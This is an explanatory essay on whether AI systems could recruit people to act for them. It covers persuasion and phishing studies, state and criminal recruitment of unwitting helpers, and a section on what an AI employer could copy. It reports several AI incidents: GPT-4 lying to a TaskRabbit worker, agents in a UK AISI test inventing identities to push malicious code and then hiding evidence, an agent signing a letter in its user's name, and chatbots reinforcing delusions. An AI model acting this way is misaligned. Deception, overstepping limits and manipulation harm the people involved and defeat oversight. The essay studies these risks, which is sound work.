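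Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The weakest result came from the task that required the most effort, clicking on the screen up to 100 times to raise money. People made only 2.3 more clicks after talking with the persuasive AI, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty. One dull task is weak evidence, but it suggests that the effect may shrink as requests become more demanding.

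The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, or across eight strategies in the second. With so few strategies, all of which worked fairly well, a modest correlation would have been easy to miss. But in the second experiment, the strategy that changed opinions most, supplying facts about the issue, increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose from all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

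The likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Facts can help to convert an opponent, but a supporter who hasn't got round to signing does not need more of them. Propaganda also usually mobilises sympathisers more easily than it converts opponents. An AI that needs helpers would therefore have reason to look for people who already want something close to what it is asking for, and to spend little effort on the rest.

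AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last of the expert experiments, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger donations from those who gave.

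The experimenters had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which is information about the act rather than the cause. Facts about the cause had also increased petition signatures, though by less than any other strategy. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI did not give detectably more than the control group.

Not every trial found that AI could move people to act. Google DeepMind's tests were harder because the control group read cards that argued for the same side as the AI. In discussions of public policy, the AI made participants more willing than the cards did to sign a petition, but not detectably more willing to donate. In discussions of investments, it got more people to stake their bonus. In discussions of food supplements, it had no clear effect on either kind of commitment.

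### Clicking on a link

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Unlike someone persuaded in conversation, the victim does not agree to anything and may not think about the email for more than a second. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent harmless imitations to 101 volunteers, most of them recruited through universities. Of those who got an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

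The tie with the experts is imprecise because each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for either could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 70%. The AI had looked up each target online, whereas the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers.

A year later, the click rate was far lower in a different group. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. These volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been unusually careful. No one was sent a human-written email for comparison, so the study cannot show whether AI made any difference.

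The studies behind the 54% and 11% click rates used different emails and different volunteers, who also had different expectations, so the gap does not show that older people are harder to fool. We can learn little about the public from a single click rate. Both studies also stopped at the click, before anybody had to type a password or send money. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) stopped even earlier and only asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because sending them to real targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

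### A week of contact

All of these experiments involve a single conversation or a few emails. Recruiting someone for anything serious would probably take longer. The closest trial to that is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which researchers who study romance scams had volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked.

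That is about ten people compared with four. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. University staff with six hours of training acted as the human partners as part of their job, and may have been less motivated than a real swindler. Still, the volunteers sent the AI most of their messages and reported more emotional trust in it. Several described it as a good listener. If larger trials confirm this, patience and constant attention may help an AI recruiter more than skill in argument.

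None of the trials cited here tested whether an AI could get someone to do something costly, risky or secret, or keep them doing it for weeks. The participants gave up pennies, typed their names or installed an app. Nobody had to lie to an employer, risk arrest or keep a promise after having time to think it over. The trials also didn't vary the pay for an errand, although Dana's 40 dollars probably did more to recruit her than anything the dispatcher wrote.

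It is hard to guess how the results would change with higher stakes. People may resist much more when they have something to lose, and a secret task gives them a reason to wonder who is asking. But the trials measured the average effect of a short conversation, while a recruiter could spend months on the few people who responded best. No ethics committee would allow researchers to persuade volunteers to commit crimes, so evidence about such requests has to come from real cases outside research.

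## How have people been recruited by employers who hid who they were?

Over the past decade, employers who hid their identities have gotten people to do things ranging from writing news articles to carrying out a killing, and trials and investigations have revealed a lot about their methods. All of these employers were people, and many were backed by a state, which limits what we can learn about an AI from these cases.

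### A prank at an airport

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards. Euronews (2019) reported that the women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show.

Their lawyers told the court that the women had earned money from similar pranks in shopping malls and airports in the previous weeks. Aisyah's lawyer said that a North Korean man had given her 4,000 ringgit (about $1,020) five days before the killing to buy tickets to Macau for more pranks, according to Gulf Times. The South China Morning Post reported that a friend of Huong's, a bar owner, told Vietnamese police how another North Korean had recruited her.

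If this account is true, the women believed they were doing the same silly job again, and every earlier prank had ended harmlessly. The recruiters therefore did not have to work up from a small request to a large one.

No court ruled on whether the women were telling the truth. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and the judge released her without acquitting her. A month later Huong pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous means and received a sentence of three years and four months, according to The Star's *New documentary set to air on Friday (Jan 29) about 'Assassins'* (2021). The evidence against Huong was stronger because, as DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes, cameras had filmed her washing her hands after the attack. She may have known about the poison or may only have wanted to get something sticky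 off her hands. In the women's favour, both were still in Malaysia when police arrested them in the three days after the attack, while four North Korean suspects had left the country on the morning of the killing.

### Rallies and articles for a Russian company

The Internet Research Agency got some Americans to act, although its Twitter posts had no measurable effect on Americans' opinions in 2016. According to the US Justice Department's summary of a 2018 indictment, the company's staff posed as American grassroots activists and recruited and paid real Americans to promote political campaigns and stage rallies. The Americans did not know they were dealing with Russians. One built a cage on a flatbed truck and another dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, the New Statesman reported (2018).

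The indictment also describes a person who stood outside the White House in May 2016 with a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. The agency's staff had said the sign was for their leader and funder, but the person didn't know who that was. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the agency, turned 55 three days later.

Most people at the rallies probably needed little persuading, because the agency offered them causes they already supported. After the election it promoted two rallies in New York on the same day, one for Donald Trump and one against him. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that the agency had organised dozens of rallies. Some drew hundreds of people, while others drew few or none. The scheme also took a lot of work. CyberScoop's *Indictments reveal how Russia's 2016 election information warfare worked* quotes an official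 who said the agency employed hundreds of people and spent millions of dollars a year, though most of that went on other things. Facebook publicly linked accounts on its site to Russia in September 2017, ten months after the election.

In 2020 people linked to the same agency hired journalists to write for Peace Data, a website they had set up to pose as a non-profit news organisation. They gave its invented editors AI-generated photographs. More than twenty journalists learned on 1 September that they had been working for a Russian influence operation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that the site had published over 500 articles in English and over 200 in Arabic since February, some original and some copied. Most of the writers the site hired were new to journalism.

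The Dhaka Tribune reported that the supposed editors approached writers in private messages, offered $100 to $250 per article and paid promptly. Laura Walters, a journalist in London, got $250 for an article that mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The writers knew what they were writing, and many presumably believed it, but they were wrong only about who was publishing it and why. Some told reporters that editors had steered their work in a pro-Russian direction, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council and written by someone who had turned down an offer from the site.

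Peace Data had operated for about seven months when Facebook removed its accounts on a tip from US law enforcement. It evidently found willing freelancers much more easily than readers, since its Facebook pages had only about 14,000 followers by then.

### Sabotage by message

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia began to rely more on people it could hire from a distance. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) reports that some of the recruiters previously found fighters for Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary company, and now look for Europeans who are short of money. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of hybrid attacks, such as arson,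 espionage and assassination attempts, before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Russia denies running such a campaign.

The most detailed public count comes from two research institutes, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95% of these people had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Some of the 172 belong to more than one of the groups below.

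| Characteristic | People | Share of the 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | 44 | 26% |
| Clear pro-Kremlin views | 26 | 15% |
| Aged 21 or under | 25 | 15% |
| Involved in football hooliganism or similar groups | 12 | 7% |
| Links to far-right extremism | 10 | 6% |

Money was the main motive, even for most of those who supported the Kremlin. Recruits often began with a simple task for very little money, then got bigger tasks and higher payments. About half of the 172 travelled to another country for the job, usually for a few hundred euros, roughly what Peace Data paid for two articles.

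*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that offers ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder. Some recruits never got their money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car but not the €10,000 his recruiters had promised.

An Estonian case shows how one recruit can bring in another. In January 2025 a Moldovan man burned down a shop as a test, and Russian military intelligence then had him attack a Ukrainian restaurant in Tallinn. The Latvian article *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, published by Jauns.lv, reports that he took along his cousin, who did not know about the Russian connection. The cousin was therefore an unwitting agent, although he knew he was burning down a restaurant. Police caught both men in Italy. An Estonian court sentenced the first man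 to six and a half years and his cousin to two and a half, of which he had to serve six months.

Accounts differ on how many recruits know their employer. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes them as "usually" unwitting. But Daly writes in *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* that more than half of the 131 people in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report knew exactly whom they were working for. Only 23 of the 131 held pro-Kremlin views. Even if all 23 were among those who knew, at least 43 people knowingly worked for Russia without any recorded sympathy for it. Concealment probably did little to recruit these people, since they knew who the employer was and still took the job.

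The recruits are also less disposable than the popular term "disposable agents" suggests. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. According to an essay in The Moscow Times (2026), Soviet services used small jobs to find people who could become long-term agents, and accepted that some would fail.

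Amateurs are still the largest group, but they may be losing ground. Poland's security service says Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found more incidents in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11. (The article also says that arson grew from 7% of all incidents to 16%, which would mean that the total fell slightly, so the overall trend is unclear.)

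The IISS concludes that the campaign has not achieved its main aim, as it has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025. RUSI points out that even a failed attack can spread fear and take up police time. That helps a state that wants disruption, but it would be little use to an AI that needed a particular building to burn down or a particular package to arrive.

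### Bank accounts, parcels and laptops

Criminals recruit far more people than spies do, usually for more routine work. A money mule receives stolen money and passes it on for a small fee. In three phases of a 2023 operation, police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. That is about 23 mules for every recruiter, either because one recruiter can manage many people or because recruiters are harder to find.

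Some money mules know that the money is stolen, and others think they are processing payments for a real company. Security Affairs reported in 2021 that, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency, criminals can recruit people without their knowing it. The published figures for the 2021 and 2023 operations don't show how many mules were unwitting. The 1,013 arrests in 2023 don't show this either, because police may let a mule go for lack of evidence as well as for innocence. Banks play a large part in catching mules, and about 400 took part in the 2021 operation, which stopped 7,000 fraudulent transactions.

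Parcel forwarders do similar work with goods. Typically, a company that claims to be in logistics hires someone to receive packages at home, check them and post them abroad. Criminals have bought the contents with stolen card details. The security journalist Brian Krebs has reported that many of these companies promise a monthly salary and stop answering messages just before the first payday. The forwarder therefore works for a month before learning that the employer was a fraud.

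Northgate, the firm that hired Dana, is close to this model. The job is legal if the employer is honest, and no single parcel would reveal a dishonest one. But the worker's name and address are on every shipment, so investigators find her long before they find the employer.

Americans who host laptops for North Korean IT workers are usually less innocent. North Korea earns money by getting its programmers remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen identities. The American host keeps the company's laptop at home so that the programmer seems to be working in the United States. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one group that placed workers at more than 100 companies, used at least 80 stolen identities and raised over $5 million. Prosecutors said six Americans who helped run it received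 about $700,000 between them.

In 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman, an American, to be the US face of a company. Over the next three years she helped North Koreans work at 309 businesses. Agents who searched her home in 2023 found more than 90 laptops, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A prosecutor called her role critical to the scheme, Fortune (2025) reported. She carried on even though her messages showed that she was worried about going to prison for falsifying federal documents. That worry shows she knew the paperwork was false, but not that she knew the workers were North Korean.

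The companies were deceived more thoroughly than the hosts. Nike said it had paid one such worker $70,000. It got ordinary programming work in return, and its staff had no reason to think they were helping to fund North Korea's weapons programme.

### Pay, deception and conviction

In nearly all of these cases, people took part mainly for money, including the women in Kuala Lumpur, the Peace Data writers, the mules, the forwarders, the laptop hosts and most of the saboteurs. A former Polish intelligence officer quoted by RUSI says money is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. Saboteurs were often given gradually bigger tasks, but the writers and parcel forwarders did much the same job from start to finish.

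Only 15% of the saboteurs, and perhaps none of the Peace Data writers, believed in their real employer's cause. Belief in the cause of a pretended employer was much more common. The Americans at the rallies came because of their own political views. ICCT describes Russian handlers who wanted a house burned down and posted an offer in a white supremacist chat group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house. Recruiters don't need to convert anyone if they can pick a cause that each audience already supports.

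The amount of deception depended on how bad the task looked. Forwarding a parcel looks harmless, so the forwarder had to be deceived only about the company. Burning a warehouse looks harmful, and the recruits who set fires mostly knew they were committing a crime, whoever they thought was paying. Kuala Lumpur is the only case here in which a recruiter may have disguised the act itself, so that people who would have refused to kill did so. If the women were telling the truth, this took weeks of rehearsal and several men who met them in person.

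Nobody has counted how many recruits suspected something was wrong. Chapman suspected it, and so did some of the Peace Data writers, who noticed that editors were steering them. People who stay in a job despite such doubts are useful to a hidden employer, because they have reason not to ask questions and, later, not to go to the police.

It is also unclear how often these operations fail. Of the first 110 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC recorded, the recruits carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, according to DW. But Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services claim to have prevented more attacks than succeeded. Both could be true if the services keep most of their successes secret, though they also have an interest in looking effective.

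### What the record leaves out

Schemes are recorded only once somebody discovers them, often long after the event. The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report counted 110 incidents up to July 2025, and by February 2026 the researchers had found another 29 from the same period. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, whereas the ICCT count includes only 15 German incidents since 2022. Some of the 320 were probably accidents or ordinary crime, but investigators cannot tell how many because they rarely identify anyone responsible.

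Recorded cases probably understate the share of helpers who are unwitting. Someone who delivers a parcel and never learns what it was for cannot report it, and police are more likely to look for the arsonist than for the person who photographed the building without knowing why. Suppose a hypothetical scheme has 1,000 helpers, 200 of whom know what they are doing. Those 200 commit the serious crimes, and police find half of them but only 5% of the other 800. The record then contains 100 witting helpers and 40 unwitting ones, so 71% of recorded helpers were witting when the true share was 20%.

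The record could also overstate how many recruits were fooled. A defendant has a strong reason to say she was fooled, and investigators usually cannot check what she believed. The Peace Data writers, about 20 people, faced less legal risk but had reputations to protect.

The known cases include almost no failed approaches. An expert quoted in OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* calls Russia's mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing", because it rarely works but costs very little. Without knowing how many people ignored an offer, we cannot estimate the chance that the next person will accept. We also can't learn much from the successful cases about how many people reported an offer to somebody else.

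### What an AI employer could copy

Much of this work already happens in writing between people who never meet. An AI could write to freelancers, invent editors, assign parcels and judge whether a recruit had done a first task well. It could also do many of the routine jobs that hundreds of people did at the Internet Research Agency. Peace Data needed plausible messages and prompt payment, and AI agents can now hire people in a similar way through online marketplaces, without a cover story.

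Physical presence is harder for an AI to replace. The men who hired the women in Kuala Lumpur met and trained them. Around 90% of the saboteurs in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, and friends and relatives often did the recruiting. Many Ukrainian refugees got the first message from someone they had known before the war. An AI could have its recruits bring in friends or relatives, as the Moldovan arsonist did with his cousin, but it would not have chosen these helpers and might not know about them.

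States also protected these schemes. North Korea's suspects could go home, and Russian handlers are safe from European courts. According to the IISS, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year*, arrests remove intermediaries but are unlikely to deter the services that direct them. So Russia can carry on even after it loses dozens of recruits and governments publicly blame it. A hostile AI has no home country to protect it, and its developers might shut it down if investigators traced even one recruit back to it. But investigators who found a fake company would first suspect criminals or a foreign government, which has usually been correct, and that could give the AI time.

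Moving money would be an obstacle for an AI, though not a decisive one. Money mule networks exist because criminals cannot move large sums through banks under their own names, and even Russia's payments in digital currency often went through human brokers. An AI could pay for an errand without a bank account, but larger schemes would probably need people to handle the money, and banks have decades of practice at finding them.

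## What have AI systems already got people to do?

There is no public record of an AI system recruiting unwitting people to serve a hostile goal of its own. But AI systems have lied to a worker, pressured a stranger, hired people and fed delusions that people acted on. To judge how close each case comes to recruitment, it helps to ask whether the system chose the approach itself, whether the person knew they were dealing with an AI, whether they complied, and what limited the result.

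### A hired worker in 2023

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, so it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

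OpenAI described the episode in its *GPT-4 System Card*, and it became a standard example of AI deception. But the testers had pointed the model to TaskRabbit, operated the browser for it and given it hints. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued later that year that GPT-4 had shown far less initiative than the news coverage implied. The model does seem to have come up with the lie itself, but hiring someone was largely the testers' idea. OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at gaining resources and copying itself without help.

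The worker asked the right question and then accepted a plausible answer, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict. The worker had little reason to ask further because so little was at stake.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a target such as protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

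Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Willison (2026) notes in *Incident Report*, a blog post that quotes AISI's technical paper, that the agent appears to have chosen this project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the task.

A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. Under one identity, it claimed to have reviewed the code, and its reasoning shows that this support was meant to look independent. After somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused to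 approve the code.

If the maintainer had agreed, they would have been an unwitting agent, passing harmful code to the project's users while believing that several people had checked it. Nobody had told the AI to deceive anyone. Someone outside the project did run the code, but they suspected it was harmful and used an isolated environment, to which the AI briefly gained access. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

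The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team noticed data leaving the test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Several features of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI's mistakes in some of the task instructions also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents with correct instructions overstepped too.

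AISI also cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may lie to a character in it without being willing to lie to a person. Its attempts to hide evidence don't settle the question, since they would make sense in a game too. The distinction matters for predicting what such a system would do elsewhere, though it made no difference to the maintainer. Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat if the agent misunderstood the situation, but they might not be enough if it knew the people were real.

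Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so its decision may have led to several of the other cases.

Experts disagree about what the incident means. Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI deception research company Apollo Research, thinks the incident should be taken extremely seriously. He points out that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

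Mitchell's description fits most of what happened, since tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking and a model could have learned that from human writing. But the developers had trained these models not to deceive people, and that training failed in this setting. A difficult assignment and too few restrictions could be enough for an AI to start recruiting people, even without a hostile goal.

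Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents a few days earlier, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. That suspicion is less plausible for AISI, which has no model to sell and had to admit its own mistakes.

### Jobs on RentAHuman

AI agents can openly offer work on RentAHuman, and willing people have been easy to find. *ИИ устроился нанимателем*, a report on the launch in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites the developer's figures of more than 10,000 people and 17 AI agents in the first 48 hours. The jobs on offer then included following an agent's owner on social media for $1, collecting a parcel in San Francisco for $40, and standing in a busy place for $100 with a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it.

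More than 776,000 people had signed up to RentAHuman by the summer, according to a figure from the platform in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its home page has since advertised over 787,000 profiles, but it doesn't give the number of completed jobs. Signing up takes little effort, and some people do it without wanting work. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST article joined mostly out of curiosity. Still, the figures suggest that many people don't mind the idea of working for an AI, so an AI with a harmless-looking errand may not need to pretend to be human.

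It is much less clear how many of the employers are AIs. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that two-thirds of the listings had come through the ordinary web page. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other entries that did not offer a task left 779.

| Poster's label | Tasks | Share of the 779 |
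|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 87% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 9% |
| Other | 31 | 4% |

The 72 tasks labelled as coming from an agent or bot appeared under only 20 names. Users or the platform assign this label, so it does not show who designed the task. Tasks from agents can also lack the label, as the February listings showed. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer who connected it.

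The best evidence of real automation is how some listings were posted. One account in Mehta and Deshkumar's data published 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to phone organisations, including a public library, and report the answers to an address that a program could read, so apparently no person had to look at the results. An agent calling itself Clawdia wanted someone to deliver an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. In each case, a person could still have set the task and left the software to do the rest.

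Completed work is even harder to find. Of the 303 listings from February, 37 were marked as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any position. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. In YeckehZaare's sample, posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. Neither study can establish a completion rate, because the "completed" label evidently doesn't prove that anyone did the work, and cancelled tasks didn't necessarily fail.

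Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes Wired reporter Reece Rogers's search for work on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which put him off. He also took a taxi to collect flyers that weren't ready. Every task he tried was advertising for an AI start-up.

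At least one person has carried out an unusual errand for a bot. In March 2026, Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez accepted a $270 offer from a bot named Klawfman to release a lobster into the sea and film it. The process was not strictly automated, since the bot had human handlers (Futurism, 2026). The handlers said the payment had been sent, but Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days for nothing. He knew he was dealing with a bot and did as it asked, but public complaints from unpaid workers would soon make it hard for such an employer to keep a secret.

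The site shows how an AI could check work it cannot see. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the tasks required photographs as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity, so workers may have to identify themselves to an employer whose own identity is unverified. Of the tasks labelled as coming from agents, 75% involved physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human. That difference is tentative, because the agent tasks were posted under so few names and many involved the same kind of fieldwork.

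### Agents with email and a bank card

Researchers and journalists have also given agents real accounts and watched what they did. In a May 2026 video, the mathematician Hannah Fry described Cass, an agent she had built with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommends the video, and Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) gives details of the experiment. Cass had email, social media accounts and a payment card, and about two weeks to work.

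Fry's team asked Cass, an AI agent, to report a pothole in Greenwich, London. Cass sent a complaint to the right place. Without being asked, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. This small deception gave the MP every reason to think a constituent had written. The pothole was real, but if the MP had taken up the matter, they would have been acting for an AI without knowing it.

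Later the team told Cass to run an online shop selling mugs, and threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold one by nine the next morning. Cass designed the mug and opened the shop without being told how. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be switched off if it didn't sell a mug. It also approached the Science Museum and posted on social media. Cass was honest about being an AI and appealed for sympathy, but people didn't respond, and it sold nothing.

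Cass was also easy to fool. Fry joined the group chat from another phone as "George", an engineer whom the team had told Cass not to trust with anything sensitive. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to disappear and that he could restore it only if Cass told him everything. Cass gave him its passwords and then posted them on a public website. An agent that recruits can trick this way would be bad at keeping a plan secret. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop for its employees, who talked it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money.

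Agents have done better when people knew about the experiment and wanted to help. Since April 2025 the non-profit Sage has run AI Village, in which several agents with their own computers pursue goals in public. In the first month the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Twenty-three people came to a San Francisco park in June 2025 for a story event that the agents had planned and a human volunteer hosted. The guests knew that AIs had invited them, and the novelty was probably much of the appeal. Sage chose the goals, and at that time viewers could advise the agents in a chat.

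Approaches to people who had shown no interest went worse. Over two weeks in 2025, Claude agents in the Village sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and Sage found that most contained errors or made-up claims. That December, another agent sent an unsolicited thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who responded furiously in public. Sage had asked the agents to perform acts of kindness but had not chosen him as a recipient.

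Ordinary paid work has gone most smoothly. An agent called Bengt, run by the company Andon Labs, hired a man named Vadim for a job, watched him through cameras, left him a review and paid him promptly. According to ProgKids, Vadim was satisfied, and having an AI as coordinator changed almost nothing for him. Andon Labs wondered afterwards whether it should tell workers beforehand that an AI is hiring them. One successful job does not establish a success rate, but apart from the harm, this is the closest case here to Dana's errand. The agent needed a clear task and money, and it did not have to persuade Vadim of anything.

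### Personas that users spread

Some people have done far more for a chatbot than Vadim did for Bengt, and for no pay. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. She had read posts by Reddit users whose chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical personality and claimed to be conscious. The users often came to see themselves as the chatbot's partner. They created websites and online communities for it, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out a similar personality in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, though she was judging from their posts.

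These users knew that they were talking to an AI and were often proud of it, so they were closer to willing allies than to unwitting agents. But their help may have rested on a false belief, if they mistook a style of text for a conscious being with wishes of its own.

Other users acted on delusions that a chatbot had encouraged. In 2025 the New York Times examined three weeks of conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened computer security, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canadian officials and others, but hardly anyone answered. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was. The delusion ended when he described the supposed discovery to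 Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real.

Of the people in these cases, Brooks came closest to being a recruit. A chatbot suggested that he contact powerful institutions, and he did so repeatedly in his own name. But no one has identified a purpose the messages served, and they did no harm because the recipients were indifferent.

In an earlier and more dangerous case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he told it he was an assassin. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. The idea of an attack was his own, and he was psychotic at the time, so no one can say whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

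Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases too. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had told her she was not crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Single cases like this show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not how much it contributed compared with everything else in the patient's life.

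### Influence without intent

A chatbot can do this without wanting anything from its users, because training on people's ratings tends to reward it for agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A system that agrees with whatever it hears will agree with a user who thinks he has found a secret, and will then help him act on that belief.

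The personas could have spread the way chain letters do. Chain letters have no intent, but the ones that people copy spread and the rest disappear. Similarly, if some prompts happen to produce a personality that users want to share, those prompts will become more common, while thousands of others go no further than one conversation.

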